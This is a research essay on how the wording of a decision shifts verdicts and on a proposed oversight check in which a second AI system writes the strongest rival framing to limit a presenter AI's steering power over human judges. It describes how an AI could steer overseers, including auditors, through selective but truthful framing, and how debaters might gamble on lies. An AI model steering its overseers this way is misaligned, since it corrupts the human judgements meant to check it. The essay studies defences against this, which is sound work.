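# Rival framings from an independent AI system as a check on who steers human decisions

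## How the wording of a decision changes the verdict

Framing is the way a description selects, orders or words the features of a decision. Two descriptions can agree on every fact and still lead similar people to opposite choices, an effect psychologists have studied for more than forty years. It matters more now because AI systems write many of the summaries and recommendations people use to decide. One proposed safeguard is to have a second, independent AI system write the strongest competing description of the same decision, so that nobody relies on the first system's wording alone. Whether this would help depends on how much wording affects choices and whether people have a settled preference that wording could distort.

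### Two problems, each worded twice

The best-known demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students in a classroom chose between two programs for fighting a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option. Saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so the 50-point difference came from the wording.

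Tversky and Kahneman explain the swing with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording supplies. Each additional gain adds less value than the one before, so saving 200 people seems more than a third as good as saving 600, and the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. Each additional loss also adds less pain, so losing 400 people feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, and the gamble looks better. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities, which strengthens the preference in each version. If values and probability weights were both linear, rewording the options could not change their order.

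Quattrone and Tversky (1988), in *Contrasting Rational and Psychological Analyses of Political Choice*, asked people to choose between two economic programs with certain outcomes. Program J meant 10% unemployment and 12% inflation, and program K meant 5% unemployment and 17% inflation. When the question gave employment rates instead, 90% for J and 95% for K, 54% of respondents chose J. When it gave unemployment rates, 36% did. The difference between the programs is five percentage points either way, but going from 10 to 5 halves the number while going from 90 to 95 barely changes it, so the extra jobs seemed more worth the extra inflation when the question gave unemployment rates.

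Wording affects experts too. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in the disease problem among university faculty and physicians. In all three populations they studied, McNeil and colleagues (1982) found that surgery looked more attractive relative to radiation therapy when they described outcomes by the probability of living rather than the probability of dying.

These are striking examples, and an effect of 50 points is not typical. The political scientist James Druckman (2001) reviewed the literature in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* and points out that the disease problem produces one of the largest framing effects on record. The effects shrink when people hold strong attitudes on the issue, take a moment to think before answering or have to give a reason for their choice. In one experiment he cites, the effect appeared when the researchers called the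 task a medical research problem and vanished when they called it a statistical one.

In Druckman's own experiment, when the options had neutral labels, 68% of student respondents chose the certain option under the "saved" wording and 24% under the "die" wording. When he named the certain option after the respondent's own political party and the gamble after the opposing party, the shares were 74% and 59%. With the party names swapped, they were 29% and 18%. The party labels therefore cut the effect of the wording from 44 percentage points to 15 and 11. But under the "saved" wording, swapping the labels lowered support for the certain option from 74% to 29%, about as large a change as the wording had produced with neutral labels. Druckman concedes that people who rely on party cues may avoid one kind of influence only by exposing themselves to another.

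### Equivalency framing and emphasis framing

Both problems above are cases of equivalency framing, which describes the same facts in different but logically equivalent words. In surveys from the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others. A newspaper can present a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Support for spending on the poor is higher when politicians present it as a way to help people get ahead than when they present it as a cause of higher taxes.

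Theories of rational choice hold that preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of how a question is worded, a rule called preference invariance. Equivalency framing breaks this rule when someone supports a program described as producing 95% employment but opposes the same program described as producing 5% unemployment. A change of mind can't explain the difference because, as Druckman remarks, it would make no sense to suppose that the person had come to care more about avoiding 5% unemployment than about securing 95% employment.

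Emphasis framing does not break the rule, because the two descriptions raise different considerations. Someone who supported the rally but opposes it after reading about the risk of violence may have decided that safety outweighs speech in this case. In the early Cold War, a survey question about whether the United States should admit Communist newspaper reporters drew 36% in favour when asked by itself. The figure was 73% when respondents had first answered whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. The added question reminded people of fairness between the two sides, which they themselves regarded as relevant, so it is hard to call it a trick.

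Whether a shift in opinion is legitimate learning depends on how it came about. If people adopt whichever consideration they heard last without weighing it, whoever chooses the emphasis determines their opinion. The evidence in Druckman's review favours a more deliberate process. Experiments by Nelson, Oxley and their colleagues found that people consciously assess how important the stressed consideration is, and other studies found that people reject frames that contradict their prior convictions. Druckman also admits that manipulation is hard to prove, because one would have to know what the person would have preferred with the best available information, and nobody observes that.

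Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* that logical equivalence is too weak a standard for treating two descriptions as interchangeable. The listener must also be unable to infer anything relevant to the choice from which description the speaker picked. In the usual example, a shopper who reads "75% lean" on ground beef may reasonably infer that beef is typically less lean than this, while "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026). On this account, a shopper who prefers the "lean" package is responding to information conveyed by the choice of words.

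Leong (2017) describes a less flattering explanation of the same behaviour, in which the word "lean" makes people retrieve favourable evidence first, and therefore more of it overall, regardless of the beef's quality. Both explanations can be true of the same shopper, but they diverge when the speaker is unusual. An inference from word choice is sound only if the speaker picks words the way ordinary speakers do, and an AI system trained to win approval might pick "75% lean" for beef of every kind. The listener would then draw a sensible conclusion from wording that no longer carries any information about the beef.

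### Whether there is a preference underneath

Invariance assumes that people have a preference before anyone asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, summarised two decades of research suggesting that people often have none and construct one while answering. Part of the evidence came from pairs of bets, which Lichtenstein and Slovic had studied since 1971. One bet offers a good chance of a small prize, the other a small chance of a large prize. Many people choose the first but put a higher price on the second, so choosing and pricing produce opposite rankings when they should produce the same one. Slovic asked in what sense preferences exist if different procedures order them differently.

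John Payne and his colleagues studied how people construct preferences. In their 1992 work, which the review *Judgment and decision making* (1998) covers, they stressed that people have several decision strategies available. Someone looking for a flat may rule out everything above a certain rent, or may weigh rent against size for each flat. The two strategies can lead to different choices, and the layout of the listings may influence which one the person uses. Simon et al. (2008) repeat a comparison that became popular in the field, that finding out what somebody prefers is more like architecture than archaeology.

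A rival view holds that preferences are stable and that inconsistent answers come from measurement error. Suppose a person leans towards option A by some amount *d*, each answer adds a random error *e* that averages zero, and the person picks A whenever *d + e* is positive. This person will sometimes give inconsistent answers without constructing a new preference each time. But random error of this kind cannot explain the disease problem, because it would affect both groups alike, and a 50-point gap between groups of about 150 people is about ten times the standard error. Tversky and Kahneman make the same argument in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, where they say that departures from rational choice are too systematic to count as random error.

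The noise view can still hold if the wording adds its own push, *b*, so that the person picks A whenever *d + b + e* is positive. Wording would then matter most when *d* is close to zero. This fits the disease problem, where both programs save 200 people on average and the two groups' shares for the certain option average 47%. It also explains why wording has weaker effects on people with strong attitudes. It is still disputed whether the leaning *d* exists before the question is asked. Very likely people have settled leanings on familiar matters and hardly any on a choice that nobody has faced before.

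If people already have a preference *d* before they read any wording, showing them several wordings whose effects cancel out might reveal it. But if they form the preference from the wordings themselves, there is no existing preference to find, and whoever chooses the wordings helps determine the verdict.

### When an AI system writes the description

Developers already use human verdicts as the standard for what AI systems should do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. Less formally, a committee may approve or reject a plan after reading an AI system's account of it. The presenter is the system that first describes the decision to the human. When people base their verdict on the presenter's description, the presenter influences the standard by which it is judged. This gives it steering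 power, meaning that its choices can change the probability of a verdict even though the facts stay the same.

An AI system can steer decisions through its wording without intending to manipulate anyone. If training rewards approval, it will reinforce wordings that earn approval along with proposals that deserve it, since the approval looks the same in both cases. Checking for false statements would not catch this. In the employment problem, a majority chooses program J when the presenter reports employment rates and program K when it reports unemployment rates, although all the figures are correct.

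El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deliberate equivalency framing would count as manipulation under these definitions, even when every sentence is true. Emphasis framing can count as rational persuasion and still do harm, because a person who reasons well from incomplete information can reach a bad decision. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate in practice, since most real persuasion mixes them.

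*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which chatbots shifted voters' preferences, talked people into conspiracy beliefs, changed moral stances and got people to sign petitions. The paper's own study is the most demanding comparison with human persuaders so far. In four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI system or a human, without learning which. In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points the ratings shifted.

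| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect against control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues known 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about 8 further hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

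The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 6.6%.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of such claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. This is a correlation, but together with the effect of limiting the AI's length and speed, it is fairly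 convincing.

These figures apply only partly to a presenter. The AI systems in these experiments argued openly for one side and chose their own facts, so the results combine the effects of selection, volume and wording, and don't isolate the effect of wording. The participants had volunteered for a paid online study, and a committee with expert knowledge might move less, since the AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points at a follow-up five to ten months later. But this fading may not help a committee that votes on the same day, when the effect is still at full strength.

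Participants were also poor at noticing when a persuader misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues include AI auditors among the people a misaligned system could persuade in this way.

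## The proposal: a second system writes the strongest rival description

The proposed safeguard leaves the presenter's description unchanged and adds a second one. A separate AI system (the rival system) uses the same facts to write the strongest competing description it can (the rival framing). The person who must decide (the judge) reads both and gives a verdict. The designer is whoever sets the rival system's training, reward, instructions, information and place in the procedure.

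### A hospital decision

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 emergency patients at a hospital survive. The hospital's board is considering a new triage procedure (a way of sorting patients by urgency) that has a 95% chance of raising the number of survivors to 930 and a 5% chance of lowering it to 730. The average number of survivors under the new procedure would be 0.95 × 930 + 0.05 × 730 = 920.

The presenter tells the board that the procedure means "20 more lives". The rival system describes it as "a one in twenty chance of 170 more deaths". Both descriptions are correct, but each leaves out something the board would want to know. The first gives an average that will never occur, because the hospital will see either 30 more survivors or 170 fewer. The second omits the 19 in 20 chance of 30 more survivors. Nobody could work out one description from the other, so this is emphasis framing, although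 the switch from lives to deaths may also have an effect.

Neither description includes the option of trying the procedure on one ward first, so a board could weigh the two perfectly and still miss the best option. Suppose the 5% reflects doubt about whether the procedure suits this hospital, so that it would work on every ward or fail on every ward. A ward with 100 patients would then have about 7 deaths if the procedure works and about 27 if it fails, a difference that would be hard to miss. If the hospital extended the procedure to the other 900 patients only after a good result, and the trial result was always correct, the average gain would be 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 17, or nearly 28 lives instead of 20.

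### Four steps and the choices at each

Someone must first assemble a record of the facts. Much of the relevant experience comes from debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers and a judge picks one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) let the debaters show the judge small pieces of a larger body of material, provided nobody can fake the pieces. They note that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave both debaters the same detective story, split into numbered sentences, and told them to add no facts of their own. A shared record makes claims easy to check, but whoever compiles it selects what goes in, so a presenter that compiled it would be choosing its opponent's material. If the hospital's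 record lists only "adopt" and "keep the old procedure", a system confined to that record will never mention the ward trial.

The presenter then writes its description, and the procedure's designer has to specify how far it may stray from the record. *Framing Matters* (2026) scores AI-generated framings on whether they keep the scenario intact, preserve the facts, shift the emphasis strongly and avoid open advocacy. Whether a framing preserves the facts is hard to judge. In one example that received full marks, the first text describes a sacrifice that "could prevent" a disaster that "might" end civilisation, while the second presents the disaster as certain and the sacrifice as guaranteed to avert it. The same error in the hospital briefing would present a 95% chance as a certainty.

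The most important choice for the rival system is what it gets to read. If it reads only the words "20 more lives", it can reword the claim but can't mention the 5% chance or the 170 deaths. If it also reads the record, it can restore what the presenter left out. Debate experiments usually give the advocates more information than the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), only the debaters could read the full story behind the question, and in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters quoted evidence from a text to the judge. A rival system might also read the record without the presenter's text. Its description would then be independent, but it could not target the presenter's omissions, and the two descriptions might be much the same.

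The designer also decides what to reward. The designer could reward the rival system whenever the judge votes against the presenter's recommendation, or only when the outcome later shows that the verdict was right. The first kind of reward is much easier to supply, because hospitals learn such outcomes slowly and never learn what would have happened under the other choice. The blog post *AI safety via market making* proposes training with a reward of the first kind. One model predicts what a person will think at the end of the procedure, and an adversary writes text meant to move the person's view as far as possible from that prediction. The hope is that if no argument can move the person away from the prediction, it matches what the person would believe after hearing all the arguments. But the adversary gets the same reward for a misleading text as for a sound one if both move the person's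 view equally far from the prediction.

The scoring rule also affects how a debater argues. Irving and colleagues point out that if only winning counts, a debater that expects to lose has a reason to gamble, as a Go player who is behind starts a large fight. It may look for a subtle argument that has some chance of proving important, or it may try a lie. Graded scores would reduce the temptation, but the judge would have a harder task.

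The order in which people hear the two descriptions may affect which one they choose. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues found that judges picked the true culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that side spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the accuser always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so the gap may partly reflect which mysteries were easier. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, worried about the opposite bias, since earlier work had found an advantage for the second speaker. They had both debaters write each round at the same time, then ran every debate again with the order of the arguments swapped. A hospital board could do something similar by showing each order to half its members.

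Another choice is whether to allow replies. A presenter that could answer the rival framing would presumably point out that the procedure saves 30 people in 19 cases out of 20, and the board would get a fuller picture than either system offered at first. A ban on new evidence in the closing turns, like the one in the detective debates, would stop the last speaker from raising a fact that nobody gets to answer. Replies also add length. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words. Such a limit probably matters a good deal, because the AI persuaders studied by Hackenburg and colleagues lost their lead over coached debaters once they had to write at human length and speed.

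Finally, the judge decides. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." A hospital board chooses an action rather than a winner, so it can think the rival system wrote the better description and still adopt the procedure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* asked judges for probabilities, so a judge who learned little from the exchange could report low confidence. A board could likewise be allowed to postpone the decision or ask for other options. Otherwise, it would have to choose between the two descriptions even if it found both inadequate.

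### What "strongest" can mean

The "strongest" rival description could mean the one most likely to change the verdict, the one least like the presenter's, or the one the facts support best.

For the hospital, the most persuasive rival framing is probably the sentence about 170 more deaths, perhaps with a vivid account of the emergency room on a bad night. The best supported framing would give both outcomes with their chances, the presenter's own average of 20 more survivors, and the ward trial. It might leave most of the board in favour. If the record also said that the procedure shortens the wait for patients with minor injuries, the least similar framing could be built around waiting times. It would have almost nothing in common with "20 more lives" and might not change any votes.

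Experiments suggest that making an AI more persuasive can make its claims less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue for political positions with 76,977 people in Britain and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive instruction told the model to supply facts and evidence. For one version of GPT-4o, that instruction also lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the conditions that combined everything that made the AI more persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

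The inaccurate claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the same researchers told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell further but its persuasiveness did not rise. Inaccuracy seems more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. If so, a designer could restrict the rival system to claims the record supports without making it much less persuasive. That would remove fabrication but not the selective use of facts, since the sentence about 170 deaths would pass any test of accuracy.

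A designer also can't count on judges to favor the better supported side on their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people first answered questions with 49% accuracy, then talked to an assistant that argued for a true or a false answer. There was no evidence that assistants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Assistants with a record of being helpful were more persuasive than those with a record of being unhelpful. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for truth. But on questions like these, people seem to rely on the source's reputation because they can't assess the claim.

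A rival system asked for a different description may agree with the presenter and merely rephrase the original. Carro and colleagues expected debaters fine-tuned to be truthful to drift towards a shared position and express the same content in different words, so they required each to keep to one line of reasoning. If the designer forbids rephrasing, the rival system must find something different to write even when the presenter's description was fair. Measuring difference by its effect on the verdict also creates a problem. If the presenter's description leads to "adopt", the furthest verdict is "keep the old procedure", and a rival system rewarded for distance would have no reason to propose the ward trial, which lies between them.

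### How the proposal differs from its relatives

Irving and colleagues designed debate for training AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides who won. The game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each system picks the line of argument where its opponent is weakest, so the judge can rely on the answer that survives instead of hearing a much longer discussion that covers every consideration. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

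A small version of the game shows how the choice of evidence can help or mislead a judge, even when debaters cannot falsify it. Both debaters saw a handwritten digit, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. With six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The liar still won on about one image in nine by choosing which genuine pixels to show. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels from the pen stroke, so an honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

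Rival framings address a case that debate mostly leaves aside. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, assumes that the quality of an AI system's output has a true value that someone could know in theory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) limits its argument to research questions that don't involve value judgements. It also concedes in a footnote that debating whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss true but subtly misleading claims and "suboptimal framings". The hospital's problem is of this sort, because no opponent can refute "20 more lives" and nothing in the record shows how many lives a 5% risk of disaster is worth.

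In the original debate design, the debaters choose their answers and may agree, so neither has to defend something it takes to be false, whereas a rival system must produce an alternative. Debate also works best between equals, and the easiest way to get equals is to use the same model twice, as Carro and colleagues did with Claude Opus 4.5. A rival framing would instead come from a separately trained system, or at least one with an opposed reward. The closest thing to rival framing in *AI safety via debate* is a suggestion for questions that depend on many pieces of evidence, where one debater summarises the evidence and the other may challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues expect this to work when the pieces combine by simple addition, but are unsure about other cases.

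Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles a presenter writing alone, except that a presenter usually chooses its own position, so the comparison gives some idea of what an opponent adds. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, human judges became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies.

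A critic is a second system that lists errors in the first system's output. A critic that looks only for false statements would find none in the hospital's briefing, because the average gain is 20. A critic that also looks for omissions would report that the briefing leaves out the risk. The board would then have the presenter's description with an objection attached, and would probably keep thinking in terms of lives gained. A rival framing gives the board another description to start from.

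The last related proposal replaces competing descriptions with a neutral summary from one system. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) suggests that recruitment tools extract the data from candidates' CVs and present it either positively for everyone or negatively for everyone. This makes sense for comparing candidates, because the same wording applies to each of them. It helps less with a single decision like the hospital's, where the summary can report survivors or deaths and neither count is neutral. Printing both counts would deal with that effect, but someone would still have to decide whether to lead with the average or the worst case.

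### Measuring steering power

Judging whether a rival system helps requires knowing how much control the presenter had without it and how much remains with it. Studies of AI influence usually compare an AI system with a condition without one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, measures how much more often people change or strengthen a belief after talking to a model than after reading a static card. This is a sensible way to find out what a given system did, but it suits framing less well. A decision has no unframed description to use as a baseline, and a system that could push people equally far in either direction might show no effect on average.

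A different measure is introduced here. A party's steering power is the highest minus the lowest probability of a given verdict that it can produce by varying its own choices while the facts stay fixed. Let *p(a)* be the probability that the board adopts the procedure after reading the presenter's framing *a*. The presenter's steering power when it writes alone is

max *p(a)* − min *p(a)*,

where *a* ranges over every framing the presenter could write. Now add a rival system *r*, which answers *a* with the rival framing *r(a)*. The presenter's steering power becomes

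max *p(a, r(a))* − min *p(a, r(a))*,

again over all its possible framings. The designer varies something else. With the presenter's framing fixed, the designer's steering power is the highest minus the lowest value of *p(a, r(a))* over all the rival systems the designer could have built, including what they read, what they earn rewards for and when they speak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the procedure has a 70% chance of being adopted under the presenter's most favourable description and a 40% chance under its least favourable. Without a rival, the presenter has a steering power of 30 percentage points. If the rival system's answers narrowed the range to between 50% and 58%, 8 points would remain. The definition does not guarantee a reduction, because a clumsy rival framing could make the presenter more convincing.

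Any real experiment tests only a few wordings, so it gives a lower bound on steering power. In the disease problem, someone free to choose between the two wordings has a steering power of 50 points. For a persuader with an opponent, the nearest figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about the four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. They measured half the difference between a side's chance of winning when it used the device and its chance when its opponent did, and found 8.6 points. This is roughly the steering power of a debater who can choose between plain and loaded rhetoric.

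Liu and colleagues conclude that showing people competing arguments would not necessarily reduce the risk of persuasion. Their result supports a weaker claim, because they rewrote only the manipulated side and kept the opponent's turns from the plain debate, so the opponent never answered the manipulated version. They also kept only manipulations that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. A rival system that reads and answers the presenter's actual text might do better, and the 30% of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than other participants did.

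Low steering power doesn't guarantee a good decision. If the board decided by coin toss, neither the presenter nor the designer would have any steering power. The measure also counts too much as steering, because it holds the facts fixed but not what the judge knows about them. If the presenter can either mention the ward trial or leave it out, and mentioning it makes boards less likely to adopt the procedure at once, the whole difference counts as steering power even though those boards learned something useful. The same is true of word choices that convey information, like "75% lean". Repeating the measurement with judges who have studied the full record would partly correct this, since any range that remains is due more to wording than to new information. The result would be less informative about a busy board, which relies on the presenter because it has no time to read the record.

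## What happens when people see two opposed framings

The case for a rival framing depends on the assumption that an opposing description will undo the effect of the first. The classic framing experiments could not test this, because each participant read only one version. Voters usually hear both sides of an issue, so in the early 2000s political scientists began giving participants both versions.

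### Both framings at once

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault ran the best-known test of opposed emphasis framings, reported in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004). They asked survey respondents whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. Support was 85% when the question stressed free speech and 45% when it stressed the risk of violence. Other respondents heard both considerations in the same question. A second experiment asked about government spending on the poor, stressing the chance to get ahead, the threat of higher taxes, or both. In both experiments, respondents' answers fitted their own political principles better when the question presented both sides than when it presented one.

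This is about the best result a supporter of rival framings could hope for. It suggests that respondents already had a leaning, that one-sided questions pulled some of them away from it, and that the two-sided question let them return. But each framing was only a phrase long, and the issues were old and familiar. A hospital board considering a new triage procedure may not have a prior leaning.

People might also choose between competing framings based on who offers each one. Hartman and Weber (2009) tested this with framings of a Ku Klux Klan rally. In their second experiment, 259 people read competing framings together. The evidence was mixed on whether a framing works better when its source shares the reader's ideology.

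Equivalency framings should be easier to cancel, because the second description adds no new consideration. In *Political Preference Formation* (2004), Druckman used four such problems, including the disease problem. Some participants answered after reading one version, and others after reading one version and then the opposite wording. The usual framing effect appeared in the first group and largely disappeared in the second.

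Druckman also had some participants discuss the problem in small groups. Discussion removed most of the effect in groups whose members had read different versions, much as the second wording had, but it did less in groups where everyone had read the same version. Druckman and Nelson (2003) found a similar pattern for emphasis framings in *Framing and Deliberation*. Their participants read an article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. The emphasis still shaped opinions after people talked with others who had read the same article, but not after they talked with people who had read the other one. A hospital board could therefore give each description to half its members and have them discuss the decision, which might provide much of the benefit of showing both to everyone.

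The size of the framing effect that a rival framing would have to cancel varies. In *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner (2022) found medium-sized effects on attitudes and negligible effects on behaviour. Political behaviour usually takes effort and comes some time after the message. A board may vote within minutes of reading a briefing, so its vote probably resembles the attitude measures more closely.

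### Strength, repetition and the contrast effect

Sniderman and Theriault's two framings were about equally persuasive. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman studied what happens when one framing is more persuasive than the other. Their main experiment was about a proposal to limit urban growth, and a smaller one was about an extremist group's rally. The participants were adults and college students.

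Chong and Druckman first had a separate group of people rate arguments for persuasiveness. For the growth proposal, they chose a strong argument in favour (it would preserve open space) and a weak one (denser neighbourhoods would build community). The strong argument against was that housing would cost more, and the weak one was that the issue was too complicated for ordinary voters. They then assigned participants to 17 conditions that differed in which arguments a person read and how often. Some read one argument once, some read it twice, some read two arguments of equal strength on opposite sides, and some read a strong argument on one side and a weak one on the other.

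The strong arguments moved opinion and the weak ones mostly did not. Repeating an argument made little difference. Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly offset each other, but when people saw a strong argument against a weak one, opinion moved toward the strong one. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it.

A weighted average describes most of this. Return to the invented numbers for the hospital, where a board adopts the procedure with 70% probability after the presenter's most favourable description and 40% after its least favourable. Suppose the rival system would write something as discouraging as the latter. If *s* is the strength of the presenter's description and *t* that of the rival framing, the probability after reading both is

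(70*s* + 40*t*) / (*s* + *t*).

The result is 55% when the two framings are equally strong, 60% when the presenter's is twice as strong, and 50% when the rival's is twice as strong. In this model, adding a rival framing always moves the result away from the presenter's preferred end, though a weak rival moves it less.

Chong and Druckman found cases that don't fit the model. Sometimes a weak argument made the strong argument on the other side more effective than it had been alone, which they call a contrast effect. In the hospital example, the probability of adoption would rise above 70%, which is impossible for an average of 70 and 40. They argue that competition leads people to evaluate the arguments. Someone who reads only about open space may accept that argument, but someone who also reads that voters are too ignorant to decide has a reason to compare the two. That reader finds the objection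 poor and ends up more confident in the proposal than before.

The effect could be stronger with a rival system, and even rational. If the board knows that a capable system searched for the strongest competing description, a weak result is evidence that there was nothing better to find. Suppose the rival system never saw the record and could object only that staff would need retraining. The board would reasonably but wrongly infer that the procedure has no serious drawback, and would have been better off with no rival framing.

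It isn't clear how often this happens. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) tested for a related effect. They gave people information that contradicted their views in three survey experiments and found no sign that it strengthened those views. They tested contrary information in general, not a weak argument beside a strong one, so their result doesn't contradict the contrast effect. But it does suggest that weak counterarguments are less likely to backfire routinely.

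A weak rival framing could do more harm if the presenter can reply to it. *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (Daniel O'Keefe, 1999) reviewed experiments on one-sided and two-sided messages. Messages that raised an opposing argument and refuted it were more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that mentioned the argument without refuting it were slightly less persuasive. If the rival system raises an easy objection, the presenter could become more persuasive by refuting it.

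### Framings that arrive at different times

People often see the second framing some time after the first. Chong and Druckman (2010) studied this in *Dynamic Public Opinion*, with experiments on urban growth and on the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001. When days or weeks separated the opposed messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Two messages that offset each other when people read them together could therefore move opinion toward the later one when people read them apart.

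Participants who evaluated each message as they read it showed the opposite pattern. They formed an opinion on the spot, held on to it, and gave the later message less weight. Chong and Druckman encouraged this in some participants by asking them to judge how each message affected their support. Their *Counterframing Effects* (2013) makes the similar point that whether a framing succeeds against an earlier, opposing one depends partly on how strong an opinion people have already formed.

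In *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion as a Function of the Timing of Speeches and Measurements*, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell (1959) varied both the delay between two opposing arguments and the delay before people judged them. They presented the two sides of a trial over damages as separate blocks. When people heard the sides a week apart and gave their verdict right after the second, the second side had the advantage. When people heard both sides in one sitting and gave their verdict a week later, the first side did. Forgetting explains the first result, because after a week the first side has faded from memory while the second is fresh. When people hear both sides together and give their verdict later, both sides have faded by nearly the same amount, so any advantage of going first can show.

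These results suggest that when a hospital board receives each framing is part of the check's design. If the presenter's briefing goes out a week before the meeting and the rival framing arrives on the morning of the meeting, a board that skimmed the briefing will probably lean towards the rival framing. A board that read the briefing closely and discussed it over the week may hardly respond to the rival framing at all. Sending both documents together would avoid most of this, although each member would still read one before the other.

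A negative framing may be harder to reverse than a positive one. In *Sticky Prospects*, Alison Ledgerwood and Amber Boydstun (2014) told some participants that a surgical procedure had a 70% success rate and then that it had a 30% failure rate. Others read the same figures in the opposite order. Participants who read the success rate first liked the procedure less after reading the failure rate, while those who read the failure rate first still disliked the procedure after reading the success rate. The failure rate had more influence whether it came first or second.

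Ledgerwood and Boydstun suggest that people find it harder to translate losses into gains than gains into losses. In one test, they told people that 600 lives were at stake and asked either how many would be lost if 100 were saved or how many would be saved if 100 were lost. Both questions required subtracting 100 from 600, but people took about 7 seconds to convert lives saved into lives lost and about 11 seconds to do the reverse. In later experiments by the same group, negative descriptions were also harder to undo in partisan politics.

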